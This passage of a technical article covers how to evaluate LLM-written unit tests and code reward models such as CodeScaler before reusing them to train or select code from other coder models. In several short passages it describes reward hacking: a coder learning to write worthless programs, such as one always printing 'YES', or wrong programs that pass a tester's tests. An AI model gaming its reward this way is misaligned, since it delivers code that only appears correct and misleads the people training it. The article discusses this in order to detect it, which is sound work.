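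The bugs may differ between languages, though. In C++, adding 2,000,000,000 to itself gives a wrong answer if the program stores the result in a standard 32-bit integer. Python's integers don't have this limit, so a tester trained on wrong Python programs never earns a reward for catching such a bug. The right output is easy to state, but the training doesn't specifically encourage the tester to choose numbers that large.

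*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) covers Java, Python and Go, but its model judges tests instead of writing them. Given source code and a new test, the model predicts whether the test will run successfully, reach new lines of code and catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, was 0.69 out of 1. The training and validation examples came from different repositories, so the model had to handle unfamiliar projects.

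The *RM -RF* dataset also suggests that context matters a great deal. About 89% of the tests in it that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote ran successfully, while the same model's pass@1 on UnLeakedTestBench was 17.8%. In *RM -RF*, the model could see the project's existing tests for the same file, which show how to call the code and what to expect from it. Bruches and colleagues also excluded projects that needed extra installation steps, and their selection of examples may have raised the success rate. Still, a tester that does poorly on an isolated function may do much better with good examples from the same project.

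## How can a tester be checked before reuse, and is another verifier better?

A team can check a tester on a few hundred problems that already have ground-truth tests, using programs from the coder it plans to judge. This shows whether that coder's correct programs pass more of the tester's tests than its incorrect ones do, and on how many problems the reverse happens. A tester that does well may still not be the best choice, because the examples in a problem statement, or a reward model that never runs the code, sometimes work as well with less compute.

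### Running the check

The problems should resemble the intended use and be new to the tester. The check then has four steps:

1. Sample programs from the new coder, with the settings planned for real use, and label each one correct or wrong with the ground-truth tests.
2. Have the tester write its tests as it normally would, and run every program on every test.
3. Run a reference solution on the tests to see which are right. If there isn't one, count a test as right when all the correct programs pass it.
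4. Calculate the test accuracy, the missed-bug rate, the shared-error rate and the margin.

Calculating the margin doesn't require the third step if each problem has only one right output per input. A correct program then passes exactly the tests that are right, so the margin is the average pass rate of the correct programs minus that of the wrong ones. The separate rates help explain a poor margin. For example, a high missed-bug rate suggests that the tester's inputs are too simple to expose this coder's bugs.

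The wrong programs used to check a tester should come from the new coder. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors its generator tends to make. Planted bugs, or programs left over from another model, could therefore make a tester look better than it is.

The ground-truth tests also need checking because they can miss bugs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of these were wrong. Looking at 16 programs per problem was enough to predict which problems had leaky tests.

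It also helps to add some worthless programs, such as one that always prints "YES". If such a program scores well on the generated tests, a coder rewarded for passing them could learn to write it.

### A worked example

Suppose the new coder writes both correct and wrong programs for 274 problems. For each problem, the team picks one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test at random, with these results:

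| Generated test | Wrong program fails | Wrong program passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 127 | 73 | 200 |
| Wrong | 67 | 7 | 74 |

The test accuracy is 200/274, or 73%. The missed-bug rate is 73/200, or 36.5%, and the shared-error rate is 7/74, or 9.5%. The correct program gains a point on 127 problems and loses one on 7, so the margin is (127 − 7)/274, or 0.44. I chose the counts to give rates similar to those that Wang and colleagues measured for CURE.

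For a rate p measured on n independent programs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The missed-bug rate comes from 200 wrong programs, each from a different problem, so its standard error is √(0.365 × 0.635/200), or about 3.4 percentage points, and its 95% interval is about 30% to 43%. The shared-error rate is based on only seven cases, and its interval is about 5% to 18%. The margin's interval is 0.37 to 0.50, so the average margin is clearly positive.

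The result would be much less certain if the 200 wrong programs came from 25 problems, with eight programs each. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. That figure comes from checkers of written answers, but if generated tests behave similarly, the 200 programs provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The standard error then rises to 7.4 points, and the interval for the missed-bug rate widens to between 22% and 51%. Adding problems is therefore better than adding programs per problem.

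### Counting the problems where the tests mislead

The average margin can favour the worse of two testers. Suppose a steady tester has a margin of 0.30 on every problem, because the correct program gains a point on 35% of tests and loses one on 5%. An uneven tester has a margin of 0.60 on 85% of problems and −0.30 on the rest, so its average is higher, at about 0.47.

With sixteen tests, the steady tester puts the correct program ahead about 97% of the time, compared with about 85% for the uneven one. More tests would bring the steady tester closer to 100%, but they can't make up for a negative margin, so the share of problems with a negative margin matters more than the average margin.

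That share is harder to measure than the average. With sixteen tests, the steady tester's margin on a single problem has a standard error of about 0.14, so a small positive margin will often appear negative by chance, and counting the negative results would overstate the share. A better method is to generate new tests for the problems with negative margins and see which come out negative again. Using 64 tests per problem would also halve the standard error.

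The team should then read the problems that remain negative. Some may have ambiguous statements, and others may allow several valid outputs and need a checker instead of a fixed answer. If the failures belong to a recognizable type of problem, the team can exclude that type and still use the tester on the rest.

It also helps to measure best-of-N accuracy directly, with the planned number of programs and tests, because whether a correct program is selected depends on the highest-scoring wrong one, which may be much harder to catch than the average wrong program.

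### Controls for a claim of transfer

A positive margin shows that the tests are useful. It doesn't show that co-training made them useful, or that reusing the tester is worth the trouble. A claim that a tester transfers to a new coder needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The tester before training | The starting model may already write good enough tests |
| The coder's own tests | A second model may be unnecessary |
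| Programs written by the tester itself | The tester may be the better coder |
| Public tests alone | The examples in the problem statement may do most of the work |
| Several testers crossed with several coders | A tester may suit its training partner better than other coders |

The crossed table needs at least two testers and two coders. Suppose tester A trained with coder A and tester B with coder B. If tester A scores 4 points higher than tester B on both coders' programs, it is the better tester. If tester A scores 4 points higher on coder A's programs but 4 points lower on coder B's, each tester has adapted to the coder it trained with, and neither is a safe choice for a third coder.

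Each comparison should use the same candidate programs and the same number of tests. The experiments with CURE, UTRL, ATGen, Code-A1 and TCS each include only some of the five comparisons.

Ma and colleagues used both CodeRM-8B and its untrained version to check programs from Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 tests per problem. CodeRM-8B accepted 16.5% of wrong programs and rejected 22.7% of correct ones, while the untrained version accepted 20.4% and rejected 30.6%. These averages don't show how many problems had a negative margin.

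### When to repeat the check

The results apply only to the programs the coder was writing at the time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters in training. It defines J as the rate at which a checker accepts correct programs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For a single generated test, J is the margin. In the paper's model of GRPO, training makes the coder better if J is positive and worse if it is negative. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 3B Qwen model on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards. They also note that both rates may drift during training.

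Random errors in the reward do little damage until they become very common. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coder's average score on unit tests peaked at 0.892 when 5% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones got the opposite reward, and at 0.869 when 30% of each did. Each figure comes from a single run.

A tester's errors aren't random, though, and a coder can learn to write the kind of wrong program that passes its tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than how often a verifier is wrong. They recommend measuring error rates on the coder's own outputs at the start and end of training. A team could also repeat the measurement at intermediate checkpoints, especially if the reward from generated tests keeps rising while accuracy on ground-truth tests stalls.

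Each repeat of the check should cover the original problems and some harder ones. As the coder improves, it will stop writing wrong programs for the easier problems, and those problems will drop out of the calculation. The average margin may then fall because only hard problems remain, even if the tester does as well as before on each of them.

The error rates don't always get worse. In one study in the survey, leaky MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

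Passing the check doesn't guarantee good training either. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard maths checker, but training with it improved the model by only 0.8 points more than training with the checker. A sensible next step is therefore a short training run, with a second run on ground-truth tests for comparison.

### Public tests and general reward models

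Public tests are the first alternative to consider, since their outputs are known to be right. LiveCodeBench has about 2.6 public tests per problem. Xu and colleagues compared public tests with generated tests and with InternLM2-7B-reward, a general-purpose scalar reward model. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program from the 7B model, before and after TCS training. The model wrote 16 programs per problem on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench, with one test for each program.

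| How the program was chosen | TACO, before | TACO, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 14.4 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 24.9 | 31.1 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| Generated tests | 18.7 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 48.8 |
| Public tests, then InternLM2-7B-reward | 27.0 | 37.7 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Public tests, then generated tests | 26.0 | 39.4 | 46.2 | 54.8 |

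Before training, the model's tests were no better than the reward model on LiveCodeBench and much worse on TACO. Public tests alone reached 46.0% on LiveCodeBench, three points more than the generated tests. Using both reached 46.2%, so the untrained model's tests added almost nothing to the public ones.

After training, generated tests beat the reward model by 5.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.2 on TACO. But when public tests had already removed some of the wrong programs, these leads shrank to 1.4 and 1.7 points. The trained tester is therefore most valuable when a problem has no examples. (TACO has no public tests, so Xu and colleagues used the first ground-truth test as one.)

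In this table, the model evaluates its own programs. The only reused tester is CodeRM-8B, which did worse than InternLM2-7B-reward at choosing among the trained model's programs. It was behind by 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 7.4 on TACO without public tests, and by about 2 points on both with them.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite with a different reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Selecting with CodeRM-8B's tests beat selecting with ArmoRM's scores for all four coders on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On MBPP+, ArmoRM did worse than random choice for three of the coders, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points for Llama3-8B, 3.9 for GPT-3.5 and 2.6 for GPT-4o-mini. It helped all four coders on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench.

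The same tester can therefore beat one general reward model and lose to another. The two comparisons also used different coders and mostly different problems, so a team can't assume that either kind of verifier will work better on the team's task.

### CodeScaler, a reward model for code

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a reward model specifically for code, unlike the previous two. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write code using DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. From these they made 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and another for the same problem that failed at least one. They then trained an existing 8B reward model to give the correct program in each pair a higher score.

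If the two scores are r₊ and r₋, the model's predicted probability that the first program is better is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₊ − r₋)))

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and training raises this probability for the correct program. Zhu and colleagues also added pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem, to teach the model to check that the code matches the question.

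CodeScaler scores code without running it, so it could rate broken code highly. To prevent this in training, Zhu and colleagues give a reward of 0 to any answer without a single block of valid Python. Other answers get ln(1 + eʳ), where r is CodeScaler's score, and this is always positive. A score of −2 becomes about 0.13, while a score of 5 stays at about 5.

The table compares coders trained on these scores with coders rewarded only for passing all the dataset's tests. It gives their average single-program accuracy on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces after training on DeepCoder.

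| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork (the model CodeScaler started from) | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM (another reward model for code) | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| DeepCoder's own tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler was the only reward model that beat the tests. The comparison somewhat favors it, though, because it was trained on solutions to these same problems, labelled with the same tests. It also gives partial credit, while the tests' reward was all or nothing. A reward based on the number of tests passed, like CURE's, might have narrowed the gap.

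One advantage of CodeScaler is that it can score programs for problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems raised the 8B coder's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. A longer run lasted 650 steps, more than four times as long as the run in which CURE's tester provided the reward. The reward and the coder's accuracy rose together in this longer run, with no sign that the coder was exploiting the scores.

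Zhu and colleagues chose among eight programs from CURE's 7B model, using either eight tests from the same model or CodeScaler. On LiveCodeBench, selection with the tests reached 43.6%, and selection with CodeScaler reached about 41.3%. Zhu and colleagues describe the results across all four benchmarks as comparable. CURE's model was testing its own programs, so a tester reused on another model's programs might do less well.

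CodeScaler was much faster than writing and running the tests, taking 0.31 seconds per problem on one A100 graphics processor instead of 3.20. It would still be faster if a team saved the tests and reused them on more programs, because running one program on eight tests took about 0.14 seconds, while scoring it with CodeScaler took about 0.04. However, a team could run many programs in parallel on cheaper processors.

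The evidence that CodeScaler transfers to other coders is thin. The only coders tested outside the Qwen family were DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both weak by current standards. Best-of-8 selection with CodeScaler on CodeContests raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 18.4% to 25.1% and Llama's from 15.9% to 21.8%. Selection with AceCodeRM solved only three or four fewer of the 239 problems.

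CodeScaler also helped with programs in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, but the Skywork model it started from did almost as well, so most of this ability predates its training on code. Training CodeScaler on programs from KodCode, whose tests are synthetic, made it a worse reward on all three benchmarks reported, so it still depends on verified tests, as the co-trained testers do.

CodeScaler's mistakes also differ from a tester's. The wrong programs it ranked first in their groups were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first in other groups. In one problem, a row of black and white balls is written as 1s and 0s, and the program must count the swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right. CodeScaler gave 4.0 to a short, correct program and 7.5 to a longer one that counts the swaps needed to move them to the left. A single small test, the row "10", exposes the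 mistake because the correct answer is 1 and the longer program returns 0.

### Choosing between tests and scores

If a problem comes with trusted examples, the best-supported approach is to run those first and rank only the programs that pass. This filter improved selection in every TCS comparison, whether the ranking used a reward model or generated tests. Without trusted examples, generated tests are better supported than reward models if the tester has passed a check on the coder in question. Using an unchecked tester is risky, as CodeRM-8B's results on TACO show.

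A scalar model is the better choice when speed matters most. For training, CodeScaler has more detailed evidence than any reused tester, including a longer run and a direct comparison with verified tests. But nobody has trained the same coder once with CodeScaler's scores and once with a reused tester's pass counts, so it isn't clear which would work better.

A scalar score could also supplement the tests by breaking ties in pass counts, which are common. None of the experiments above tested this. Another option is to show the reward model what happened when the program ran. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), this generally made reward models better at judging code, but one model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. A combined verifier therefore needs the same check as a tester.
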